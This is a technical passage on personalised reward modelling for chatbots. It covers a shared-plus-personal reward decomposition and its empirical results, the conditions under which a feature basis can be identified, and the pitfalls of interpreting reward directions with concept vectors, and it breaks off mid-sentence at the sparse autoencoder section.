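Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, makes this comparison possible. It writes each person's weights as w̄ + δ, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ is personal. If e is the embedding of a prompt and response, that person's reward is

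e · V(w̄ + δ)

where the columns of V are the features. Setting every δ to zero leaves one reward for the whole population, so the drop in accuracy measures what the personal terms contribute.

The method fits V, w̄ and every δ at once by minimising

−(average log-probability of the choices) + λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ × (average of ‖Vδ‖² over people)

Each term depends only on the products Vw̄ and Vδ, which stay the same under a change of basis. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only the population direction, Vw̄, and each person's reward direction, V(w̄ + δ). They accept the ambiguity in the basis so that weights can be negative.

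The boundary between shared and personal is also ambiguous. One can add any vector to w̄ and subtract it from every δ without changing anybody's reward, so the comparisons can't determine where the shared part ends. The penalties decide this. Setting the derivative with respect to such a shift to zero gives

Vw̄ = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂) × (average of everyone's reward directions)

Eldagla and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 10 in their main analysis of the population direction, which makes the fraction 0.999. So at the minimum, the population direction is almost exactly the average person's reward direction, which is a reasonable meaning for "shared".

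Eldagla and colleagues tested Reward Basis Decomposition on PRISM and on 200 English-speaking participants from Community Alignment, a larger collection of chatbot comparisons from five countries. These participants had a median of 225 comparisons each, and the existing reward model predicted 64.0% of their held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition was about 3 points better for every number of features tried, from 1 to 20, while LoRe was about 3 points worse with five or more features. LoRe had nearly memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of those choices but only 61% of new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to the penalties in their method rather than to a more flexible model.

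The whole 3-point gain came from the population direction. Setting every personal term to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Weakening or removing the penalty on the personal terms made no difference, and the personal terms didn't improve accuracy even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

The method did no better on 60 people whose data it had not used to learn the features. Using the population direction for all 60 beat the existing reward model by 2.9 points. Fitting a personal term to 5 of a person's comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, which is within the noise, and fitting it to 50 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

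On PRISM, the population direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices in one fit, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own reward direction predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen person's direction.

The population direction learned from PRISM didn't transfer well to Community Alignment, where it predicted 59.8% of choices. The existing reward model predicted 63.6%, and a direction learned from Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. The taste that PRISM's participants shared when judging its replies therefore isn't necessarily one that people have in general.

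### Could the method have missed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can detect personal tastes by creating 60 simulated users with known tastes. Each user liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. All of the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had instead judged responses written to suit them, a single direction that identified tailored responses could have appeared to predict everyone's taste. The users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs.

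On one split of these data, a single direction for everyone was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time. Over four runs, users' own directions beat other users' directions by an average of 40 points. For the real people, the difference was about zero.

In the simulation, Reward Basis Decomposition needed fewer features than LoRe because it allows negative weights. It reached 89.0% accuracy with one feature, since a negative weight can represent a user who dislikes what others like. With one feature, LoRe gives everybody the same reward, because the only weight must be 1, and its accuracy was 50.9%. LoRe reached 88.8% with two features, which can be a direction v and its opposite −v. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a reward of 0.8v, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.8v. These two features represent people for and against the same thing, though they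 could be mistaken for two separate tastes.

The success of a single signed feature also means that the simulated users were simpler than their ten qualities suggest. With one feature, every user's reward is a multiple of the same direction, so users can differ only in which side they take and how strongly. Predicting choices was also easier than identifying users. When Eldagla and colleagues matched each recovered direction to the most similar planted direction, only about half of the users were matched to their own.

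In a second test, they planted preferences in the real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the embedding, removed the participants' existing preferences along it, and made one group prefer responses with more of it and the other group prefer responses with less. The added signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with about 15 comparisons per person, so PRISM has enough data to reveal a division of this size.

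Neither test rules out weaker differences, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge, or differences that take another form. The planted tastes in both tests were directions in the embedding, so the embedding could express them. Real differences may depend on information that the embedding has lost, since it comes from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone. Barreto and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a reward model on pooled choices and then refitted only its final layer to each new rater. It predicted no better than the unpersonalised model, while the features they learned with the raters kept apart did better. Eldagla and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against large personal differences that are linear in this embedding, but people may still differ in ways that a better representation would reveal.

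### Different directions, nearly the same scores

Reporting reward directions removes the ambiguity from M, but the directions can still be poorly determined. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, yet the scores they gave to held-out comparisons had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices correctly, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction.

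A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates. Responses differ a lot in the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and much less in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two halves of the population give these reward directions:

- (1, 0.68)
- (1, −0.68)

The cosine between the two directions is (1 − 0.68²) / (1 + 0.68²) = 0.37. To get the correlation between their scores, we multiply 0.68² by the second coordinate's variance, 0.3², which gives about 0.04. The correlation is then (1 − 0.04) / (1 + 0.04) = 0.92. One direction rewards the second coordinate and the other penalises it, but that coordinate varies so little that the difference seldom changes which response wins.

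This ambiguity changes the rewards slightly, whereas a change of basis leaves them the same, so more data would help, though slowly. The error in an estimated weight is roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its coordinate. Estimating the second coordinate's weight as precisely as the first's would take about 11 times as many comparisons, or comparisons chosen to differ more in that coordinate. If responses never differed in it, no number of comparisons would reveal its weight.

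Agreement between repeated fits can hide this problem. The ten random starts that gave a cosine of 0.9999 all used the same data. With different divisions of the data into training and test sets, the cosine fell to 0.86, but those training sets still overlapped heavily. Only the comparison between the two separate halves shows how much the direction depends on who took part. Accuracy can also level off before the direction settles, so a developer who watches only accuracy may stop training too early. After 1,500 steps, accuracy was 68.0%, within 0.2 points of its final value, but directions from different starts had an average cosine of only 0.82.

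If two estimates of the same population's taste have a cosine of only 0.37, a low cosine is weak evidence of a difference in taste. Eldagla and colleagues treat the near-zero cosine between the population direction and the existing reward model as one sign that the two differ, but the population direction's higher accuracy on the same comparisons is better evidence. The same caution applies to the cosines they report between the population direction and named concepts.

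Either half's direction would be good enough for predicting choices between ordinary replies. Using one to train a chatbot is riskier, because training pushes the chatbot towards replies with unusually high rewards, and these may differ from ordinary replies in directions that the data hardly cover. In the example, raising the second coordinate by 3 adds about 2 to the reward under one direction and subtracts about 2 under the other. Two chatbots trained on these rewards could develop opposite habits, even though the people in both halves made almost the same choices.

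## Which assumptions or data can single out one basis?

Ordinary squared penalties leave at least the rotations undetermined, so interpreting individual weights requires either a stronger assumption, one that fails once the features are mixed, or data that depend on the features or the weights separately. The table lists the main options for K features, where K is the rank of R. "Scale" includes changes of sign.

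| Assumption or data | What stays free if it holds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each person uses only a few features | Order and scale | Everyone shares a value |
| Weights are non-negative and sum to one | Usually a range of bases | Nobody cares about one feature only |
| Weights are independent and non-Gaussian | Order and scale | Weights are correlated |
| Weights are independent and change at different speeds | Order and scale | Two speeds are equal |
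| Each setting multiplies everyone's weight on a feature by the same factor | Order and scale | People react differently to a setting |
| People label L of the K features | K(K − L) numbers | Unlabelled features absorb labelled ones |

### Few features per person

Suppose each person cares about only a few features, and different people care about different ones. Mixing the features then usually turns zero weights into nonzero ones. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, proved when this is enough to fix the basis. They consider many prediction tasks that share features, and a task corresponds to a person here. Their basic conditions, such as K people with linearly independent weights, only determine the features up to an invertible M. Two more conditions do the rest:

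- Among people who use the same set of features, the weights vary enough that no fixed combination of them is zero for more than a negligible share of people.
- For every feature, the people who ignore it use all the other features between them.

Under these conditions, if a basis reproduces everyone's reward with no more nonzero weights per person, on average, than the true basis, then its features are the true features up to order and scale.

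The proof counts nonzero weights. In another basis, each new weight is a fixed combination of a person's old weights. By the first condition, it is nonzero for almost everyone who uses at least one old feature in that combination. Because M is invertible, we can pair each old feature with a different new weight whose combination includes it. Almost everyone who used the old feature then has a nonzero value for its paired weight, so the count can't fall. It stays the same only if people who don't use the old feature don't use any other feature in the combination either. By the second condition, every other feature is used by some of those people, so the combination can include only the old feature.

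Lachapelle and colleagues also show what happens without the first condition. Three people have weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In a basis where each feature mixes all three of the original ones, the same people have weights (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Everyone still has two nonzero weights, so sparsity can't distinguish the two bases. A fourth person with weights (1, 2, 0) would let sparsity distinguish these two bases, because that person's weights in the mixed basis are (1, 1, 5), all nonzero.

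The second condition is likely to hold when there are many people. If each person uses each of the K features independently with probability p, the chance that N people fail to meet the condition is at most K(K − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᴺ. With 20 features and p = 0.5, this bound is about 0.4% for 40 people. With p = 0.9, 112 people are needed to bring it below 1%.

Sparsity can't single out one basis if everyone shares a value, no matter how many people are in the data. Suppose everyone values accuracy and only some people value warmth. An analyst can replace the warmth feature with warmth plus c times accuracy. Each person's reward stays the same if the new feature keeps the old warmth weight and the accuracy weight falls by c times that weight. People who don't value warmth keep their old weights, and the others still have two nonzero weights. Sparsity therefore can't determine how much accuracy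 belongs in the "warmth" feature, or how much weight the people who value warmth put on accuracy.

Ng and colleagues adapt this argument to reward models, treating each human labeller as a task, but seek only the factors that all labellers share. They prove that one can recover these factors as a group without separating them. They also point out that a bias common to every labeller looks the same as a genuine preference, so if all the labellers favour long replies, the method keeps length as a shared factor.

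Penalising the number of nonzero weights is computationally intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalised a measure of the weights' absolute size instead. They tested this on images of coloured shapes with six known factors, such as wall colour and orientation. Each task was to predict a weighted sum of a random subset of the factors. For some penalty strengths, the method recovered the individual factors even when they were highly correlated. But an analyst who doesn't know the true factors has no simple way to choose a good strength. Lachapelle and colleagues note that held-out accuracy doesn't help, because features that mix the factors can fit the data equally well.

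### Non-negative weights that sum to one

LoRe's constraint narrows the choice of basis more when people differ more. Suppose a person's reward is s × detail + (1 − s) × warmth, and s runs from 0.3 to 0.7 across people. These rewards lie between 0.3 and 0.7 on a line with warmth at 0 and detail at 1. Any two points on the line that enclose this range can serve as the features, because everyone's reward is then a weighted average of the two.

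| First feature | Second feature | Weights on the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| detail | warmth | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 detail + 0.3 warmth | 0.3 detail + 0.7 warmth | 0 to 1 |
| 1.2 detail − 0.2 warmth | 1.2 warmth − 0.2 detail | 0.36 to 0.64 |

If some people cared only about detail and others only about warmth, s would run from 0 to 1. That would rule out the second row, whose features would no longer enclose everybody, but not the third.

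The analyst therefore also needs a limit on the other side. One option is to assume that, for each feature, someone cares about that feature alone. The features are then the rewards of the two most extreme people. This gives the correct features if s runs from 0 to 1. If s runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the analyst gets the second row, which still fits perfectly but makes two people with mixed tastes appear to care about only one feature each.

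Another option is to require non-negative features too. A reply with some warmth and no detail has a negative score on the first feature of the third row, so one such reply rules out that row. If there are also replies with detail and no warmth, and people who care about only one of the two, the basis is unique up to order. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden used conditions of this kind in 2003 to show when non-negative factorisation recovers the parts of an image.

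Requiring each feature's scores to be positive can't single out one basis if the data are only comparisons, because adding a large enough constant to a feature's scores makes them all positive without changing anyone's choices.

### Independent weights and varimax

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1930s, when they tried to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) gives the example of an exam whose questions depend on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. Rotating the two axes doesn't affect how well they fit the answers. Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that gives the most zeros, and recalled that statisticians protested strongly.

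In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned this idea into a formula called varimax, which is now in most statistical software. It chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared entries in each column. If the columns are perpendicular and have a fixed length, as after a principal component analysis, this is the same as maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the entries.

To see why fourth powers help, suppose people's weights on two features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Independent weights are uncorrelated, and requiring the new weights to be uncorrelated with variance 1 leaves only rotations and reflections. Now let κ be the average fourth power of a weight. This is its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of the distribution are. If both weights have the same κ, then after a rotation through an angle θ each new weight has kurtosis

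3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

Suppose that, for each feature, 90% of people have a weight of zero and the rest have weights of about 3.2 or −3.2. The kurtosis of the weights is then 10. Rotating the axes by 45° lowers it to 6.5, so varimax chooses the original axes. Rohe and Zeng proved that varimax recovers the original axes, up to order and signs, whenever the weights are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. They also proved that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, so Thurstone's search for zeros and Kaiser's use of fourth powers can lead to the same axes.

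For Gaussian weights κ is 3, and the formula gives 3 at every angle. No other statistic can identify the angle either, because the joint density of two independent Gaussian weights is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin and so stays the same after any rotation. According to a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this property.

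Varimax also fails when the weights have light tails. If they are spread evenly between two limits, κ is 1.8, and rotating the axes by 45° raises it to 2.4, so varimax picks the most thoroughly mixed axes. Independent component analysis, a related family of methods, avoids this by using departures from the Gaussian in either direction. It can tolerate one Gaussian weight but not two, because two would form a round cloud with no preferred axes.

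Even when the factors have heavy tails, a finite sample may not be enough to single out one basis. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) shows when varimax succeeds or fails as the kurtosis approaches 3 or the number of factors grows. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) keeps the same assumptions about the factors but finds the axes one at a time.

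Independence is often a less plausible assumption than sparsity. For the animal that moves between home and water, one weight rises exactly as the other falls, so their correlation is −1. On the images of coloured shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues found that strong correlations between the factors severely harmed the performance of independent component analysis, while the sparse method still performed well.

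An analyst also has to decide whether to assume that people's weights are independent or that the features' values across replies are, because the two assumptions can give different bases. For example, people's concern for politeness and their concern for length might be independent even though polite replies tend to be long. Rohe and Zeng allow for this by rotating the weights and the feature values separately and putting a third matrix between them. The notation R = UA has no such matrix, so the analyst has to choose one of the two assumptions.

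### Weights that change at different speeds

Correlations over time can single out one basis even when the weights are Gaussian. Suppose the weights are an animal's thirst and alarm, which vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Thirst changes slowly, so its values a minute apart have a correlation of 0.9, while for alarm the correlation is 0.2. Rotating the weights by 45° gives two new weights, their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The new weights are uncorrelated at any one moment, but the correlation between one of them now and the other a minute ago is (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35. For the original weights this correlation is 0, and only reordering them or changing their signs keeps it at 0. If thirst and alarm had the same correlation over a minute, it would be 0 for every rotation.

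The random walks that Ashwood and colleagues assumed for their mice's weights can't single out one basis, even with a different step size for each map. Step size depends on the map's units, so the analyst can rescale the two weights to have equal steps. Any rotation of the rescaled weights then gives another pair of independent random walks.

An experimenter can also change one weight on purpose. If a drink lowers only the animal's water weight, from 1.0 to 0.2, the reward falls by 0.8 at the water and stays the same elsewhere. The change in reward is therefore a multiple of the water feature and identifies it up to scale. Home plus any multiple of water would still fit equally well, so the home feature remains uncertain until a second experiment changes the home weight alone. If the drink also makes the animal keener to go home, the change in reward is a mixture of both features and no longer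 identifies the water feature.

### A third index

So far R has had two indices, situations and contexts. A third can fix the basis if it affects the weights in a simple way. Suppose people judge replies both at work and at leisure, and everyone's weight on detail is half as large at leisure as at work, while their weight on warmth is three times as large. The weights can still differ from person to person by any amount.

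Let p and q be a person's weights on the sum and the difference at work. The weight on the sum at leisure is then 1.75p − 1.25q, which depends on both p and q. The model only allows a change of setting to multiply each weight by its own factor, so this rules out the sum and difference, along with every other mixture.

The analyst doesn't need to know the factors. Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards at work and at leisure for K people and K situations, chosen so that the matrices are invertible. If B₁ and B₂ are diagonal matrices of factors, then R₁ = UB₁A and R₂ = UB₂A, and therefore

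R₂R₁⁻¹ = U(B₂B₁⁻¹)U⁻¹

The features are the eigenvectors of the matrix on the left, so multiplying by the matrix only rescales them. They are unique up to order and scale if the ratios of the factors, here 0.5 and 3, all differ. If leisure tripled both weights, every basis would fit.

A theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 covers any number of settings. Let k_U be the largest number such that every choice of that many columns of U is linearly independent. Define k_A in the same way for the features' weights across people, and k_B for their factors across settings. The decomposition is unique up to order and scale if

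k_U + k_A + k_B ≥ 2K + 2

With only one setting, k_B is 1, so the left-hand side is at most 2K + 1, one less than required. Two settings are enough for any number of features if U and A have full rank and no two features change in the same proportion.

The assumption fails if leisure makes Ana care more about warmth and Ben care less about it. Each person then needs separate weights for each setting, so the third index only adds columns to R and doesn't constrain M any further.

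### Labels

The most direct way to single out one basis is to have people rate replies on each feature. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts qualities that people have labelled, such as politeness and accuracy, and then computes its output from those predictions alone. If the labels cover all K features, M must be the identity. The labels don't have to cover every reply. Rating 20 replies on 20 qualities gives 400 numbers, which are enough to determine M if the ratings are exact and linearly independent and the learned features span those qualities.

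Labelling a feature does not by itself fix the weight on it. Suppose the features are politeness and length, and the labels fix only politeness. The other feature can then be replaced by d × length + c × politeness, for any c and any nonzero d. Its weight becomes the old length weight divided by d, and the politeness weight falls by c/d times the old length weight. The politeness weight therefore depends on the choice of c and d, but the weight on the *unlabelled* feature is fixed up to scale. If Ana's weight on that feature is twice Ben's, it is twice Ben's in every basis the labels permit, even though the labels don't determine what the feature is.

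With L labelled features out of K, M still has K(K − L) free numbers. Labelling 5 of 20 features leaves 300 of the original 400, and labelling 19 leaves 20. To interpret the weights on the labelled features, the analyst has to restrict the unlabelled ones too, for example by requiring them to be uncorrelated with the labelled ones across a stated set of replies, as *ODIN* does for quality and length. If the labels enter training only as a penalty, a labelled feature can also become mixed with others. The "politeness" output may then drift towards length whenever the improvement in predicted preferences outweighs the loss in label accuracy.

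Labels for an unwanted quality can be used to remove it without identifying the other factors. The method of Ng and colleagues keeps only the factors that are independent of a measured attribute, such as length. Data from two different values of the attribute can be enough, provided that the probability of every event involving the unwanted factors differs between them. The method still returns the wanted factors in an arbitrary mixture.

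Labels for the total reward don't help to choose a basis, although they can settle other ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models each reply with an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement. Comparisons can't determine the level of r or the common scale of r and s, so the paper adds two yes-or-no labels for each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%. Then r is 1, because half the distribution lies above 1, and s is also 1, because 84% of a Gaussian lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean. The labels determine r and s for every reply, relative to the thresholds. But if r is a weighted sum of learned features, every M still fits the labels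 equally well.

### A causal guarantee that stops short

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward model's embedding into 128 numbers meant to represent the causes of people's preferences and 512 meant to represent everything that merely accompanies them, such as length. The reward depends only on the 128. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the 512, and training adjusts the embedding to make those predictions fail.

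The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the learned causal factors match the true ones up to an invertible transformation. The proof considers several environments that differ only in the irrelevant factors, and it requires the learned factors to have the same distribution in each. If the learned factors depended on anything irrelevant, some range of their values would be more common in one environment than in another, violating this requirement. The proof also requires the true factors to be a minimal sufficient statistic for the reward, meaning that they contain everything needed to predict it and can't be compressed further without losing some of that information. The learned factors therefore can't merge two different values of the true ones, because that would be such a compression.

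This guarantee is useful for keeping length out of the reward, but it doesn't determine the invertible transformation, which someone reading the weights needs to know. That transformation can even be nonlinear, like the earlier "quality" feature that included the square of length.

The minimality requirement can also merge separate features into one. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and kindness plus independent noise, the weighted sum alone is enough to predict it. A minimal statistic then contains one number rather than two, and the theorem recovers only that sum, possibly on a distorted scale. This is the earlier case of a reward matrix with a single column, which can't show that two concerns are separate.

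Yang and colleagues tested the reward as a whole, so their experiments are not evidence about what any of the 128 numbers means. When they replaced the correct final answer of a mathematics solution with a wrong one, their model gave the wrong version a lower reward in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for a standard reward model. Their model's rewards also varied much less with the length of the solution. These results are good reasons to prefer the model for training a chatbot.

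### Do these assumptions only move the choice elsewhere?

An analyst who chooses sparsity or independence as the criterion has arguably already chosen the basis. The animal example gives some support for this. The weights on home and water contain no zeros, whereas the earlier description of the animal as drifting from an early mood to a late one has two, so an analyst who looks for sparse weights would choose the moods. Sparsity also fails to pick a unique basis, because using the early and middle rewards as features, or the middle and late ones, gives two zeros as well.

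The objection holds for these data but not in general, because larger data sets can contradict some of the assumptions. Suppose people's weights have no special pattern, so that any K people's weights are linearly independent. Then, in any basis, each feature's weight can be zero for at most K − 1 people. With K = 20 features and 1,000 people, no basis can have more than 380 zeros among its 20,000 weights. If an analyst finds a basis with 10,000 zeros, the pattern comes from the people's weights and not from the analyst's preference for zeros. With noisy estimates, the analyst would have to count weights near zero and compare that count with the result of the same search on simulated data without the pattern.

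Sparsity also affects prediction. Lachapelle and colleagues simulated 100 features, of which only five affected the outcome, and fitted a model that favours zero weights. With the true features, the model explained more than half of the variance in new data after 25 observations and reached its best performance after 50. With randomly rotated features, it explained almost nothing after 25 and needed about 150 to perform as well. Held-out accuracy can therefore help to choose between bases when each person has answered only a few questions and the fitting method favours zero weights. The advantage disappears with plenty of data, or with a squared penalty, which rotation does not change.

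Independence has a visual check that goes back to Thurstone. If most people have a strong weight on only one or two factors, a scatter plot of two principal components shows streaks radiating from the centre, and the right rotation lines them up with the axes. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, described by the words they contain. Thurstone warned that if the points are spread evenly inside a circle, the plot is unconvincing wherever one draws the axes. Varimax still returns a rotation in that case, so the analyst has to check the plot or the kurtosis before trusting it.

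A third index allows a similar test when there are three or more settings. Every pair of settings must give the same eigenvectors, and they generally won't if people react to the settings in different ways. The assumption that weights are non-negative and sum to one can't be tested with two features, because people's rewards then lie on a line, and any stretch of a line has two ends. With three features, the rewards lie in a plane and may fill a triangle, whose corners suggest three features, or a disc, which has no corners.

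Passing such a test shows that a population varies along certain axes, which is a fact about R, but not that each axis is a separate concern in anybody's mind. If engineers like replies that are terse and technical, and few other people care about either quality, the sparsest basis may combine the two into one feature. To find out whether the two are separate concerns, a researcher would need people who value one without the other, or an experiment that changes one weight alone.

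A more basic problem for chatbots is that all these remedies except labels depend on differences between people or between settings, and the estimated differences between people may not be reliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added nothing reliable to predictions on PRISM or Community Alignment. If the fitted differences between people are mostly estimation noise, varimax or a sparse penalty will still return a definite basis, but that basis will mostly reflect the noise.

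## Do named concepts or sparse autoencoders supply the right basis?

Having people rate replies on every feature is expensive, so researchers who audit reward models often use cheaper methods to name features. One method compares the reward direction with vectors for named concepts, such as confidence or formality. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. Both methods can give a readable description of a reward, but the description may change with the example texts, the embedding's coordinates or the random seed, even when the reward stays the same.

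### Comparing a reward direction with a concept

An auditor builds a concept vector from examples:

1. A language model writes pairs of replies to the same prompts. One reply in each pair has much more of the concept than the other.
2. The reward model computes an embedding for every reply.
3. The auditor subtracts the embedding of the "low" reply from that of the "high" reply and averages the differences over all pairs.
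4. The auditor calculates the cosine between this average and the reward direction.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), an open-source toolkit for reward models, includes these steps. Eldagla and colleagues applied them to the population direction they had fitted to Community Alignment. They used eleven concepts and 550 pairs of replies written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A reply's reward is the dot product of its embedding with the reward direction, so the dot product of the concept vector with the reward direction is the average reward of the high replies minus that of the low ones. A positive cosine between the concept vector and the reward direction therefore means that the high replies in these pairs get more reward on average.

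The sizes of the cosines are harder to interpret, so Eldagla and colleagues compared each one with the cosines of 10,000 random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so 95% of them lie within about 0.03 of zero. Seven concepts fell outside that range: confidence (0.077), helpfulness (0.065), fluency (0.062), diversity (0.060), formatting (0.053), repetition (−0.041) and factuality (0.035). When Eldagla and colleagues randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies and refitted the direction, no concept stood out, so the alignments come from people's choices and not just from the shape of the embedding.

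A cosine of 0.077 means the concept accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length. But a small cosine doesn't always mean a small effect. The population direction is nearly perpendicular to the original reward model's direction, so removing its component along that direction left 99.85% of its length. Yet the correlation between the two directions' scores fell from 0.749 to 0.078, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.3%.

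The seven alignments are also not seven separate findings, because the concept vectors overlap. Eldagla and colleagues measured the overlap by the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is each singular value of the set of vectors divided by the sum of them all. Eleven perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 11, and eleven identical ones have an effective rank of 1. The eleven concepts scored 3.48. Five of them, all to do with quality, scored only 1.54 together, and the vectors for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98. This doesn't mean that people can't tell safety from good values. Claude may have changed both at once when it wrote the pairs, or the embedding may not distinguish them.

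Nadaf's results also suggest that concept vectors capture more than the concepts they are named for. In the reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from, the cosine with the reward direction was 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. Hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence, so we would expect the two cosines to have opposite signs. Perhaps the replies that were high in each concept shared some other quality that the model rewards, such as more careful writing.

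### The cosine depends on the embedding's coordinates

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, politeness and length, and the reward direction is (−0.2, 0.5). The politeness vector is (1, 0), so its cosine with the reward direction is −0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.5²), or −0.37. If we measure length in units ten times as large, the reward direction must become (−0.2, 5) to give the same rewards. The cosine changes to −0.04, but the dot product is still −0.2.

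Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain the general problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Concept vectors and reward directions are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix B turns every embedding e into Be, a concept vector c becomes Bc, while a reward direction v must become (B⁻¹)ᵀv. Their dot product stays the same, but their cosine generally changes unless B is a rotation, a reflection or a uniform rescaling. The effective rank also generally changes under any other B.

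Reward models built on Llama, including this one, allow such a change. Their last step before computing the reward is to multiply each coordinate by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching entry of the reward direction changes the cosines but leaves every reward the same.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows the same ambiguity in ordinary language models. These models predict the next word from the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the angles between word vectors. Because training depends only on the predictions, it gives no reason to measure angles with the ordinary dot product.

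Their remedy is a "causal inner product", a replacement for the dot product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Switching from English to French, for example, doesn't require switching from male to female. Park and colleagues assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, which leads to their estimate

⟨c, c′⟩ = cᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ c′

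where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Multiplying the word vectors by A turns this matrix into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel. The formula is a form of whitening.

The corresponding cosine between a reward direction and a concept vector is

v · c / √(vᵀΣv · cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. If politeness and length are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 in the original units, this gives −0.37 in both sets of units. An auditor can also leave out the second factor under the root. The result is then the average gap in reward between high and low replies, in standard deviations of the reward, which is easier to explain.

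An answer that doesn't depend on the coordinates can still depend on the data. Park and colleagues sample words uniformly from the vocabulary because concepts may be correlated in ordinary text, for instance if French texts were mostly about men. An auditor similarly has to choose which replies to use for Σ. Finding perpendicular concepts also doesn't confirm that the inner product is the right one. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and shows that random, untrained word vectors have the same geometry after whitening.

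### One concept, two writers

Eldagla and colleagues tested how much a concept vector depends on which language model wrote its examples. They gave two models the same prompts for six concepts. They also split each model's example pairs in half and built a vector from each half.

| Concept | Cosine between halves, for the less consistent model | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|---|
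| Creativity | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.981 | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.956 | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.942 | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.952 | 0.758 |
| Repetition | 0.850 | −0.248 |

The last column averages 0.667, but without repetition the other five average 0.85. A shortage of examples can't be the main cause of the disagreement, because each model's two halves agree closely, with cosines from 0.85 to 0.99.

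Both sets of repetition texts looked correct on inspection, yet their vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. The models may also have changed something besides repetition. Suppose one model's repetitive replies were longer than its other replies, and the second model's were shorter. With coordinates for repetition and length, the vectors might be (1, 1.29) and (1, −1.29), whose cosine is about −0.25. Splitting one model's pairs in half would not reveal this, because both halves would have the same difference in length.

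Eldagla and colleagues note that the disagreement between writers is larger than the alignments they want to interpret. The two can't be compared directly, since one is an angle between concept vectors and the other is between a concept vector and the population direction. But even concept vectors that disagree only moderately can align very differently with the population direction. The first confidence vector has a cosine of 0.077 with the population direction and 0.758 with the second confidence vector. From these numbers alone, the second vector's cosine with the population direction could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.71. It would be about 0.06 if the part of the second vector orthogonal to the first is also orthogonal to the population direction.

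The results were closer to the second case. With the other model's vectors, the concepts ranked in the same order, but diversity no longer stood out from random directions. The ranking is therefore better supported than the result for any single concept. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging the vectors from several models. Averaging would cancel the length difference in the example above, but it can't remove a pattern that all the models share.

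Some qualities can be measured directly, without a concept vector. Eldagla and colleagues counted the words in 66,540 held-out pairs and found that people preferred the longer reply 50.8% of the time, so length alone hardly predicts these choices.

### Expanding a reward in a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Its first half, the encoder, turns an embedding e into a long list of activations z, most of them zero. In the common "TopK" design, only the k largest activations are kept. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding from a dictionary of directions dᵢ:

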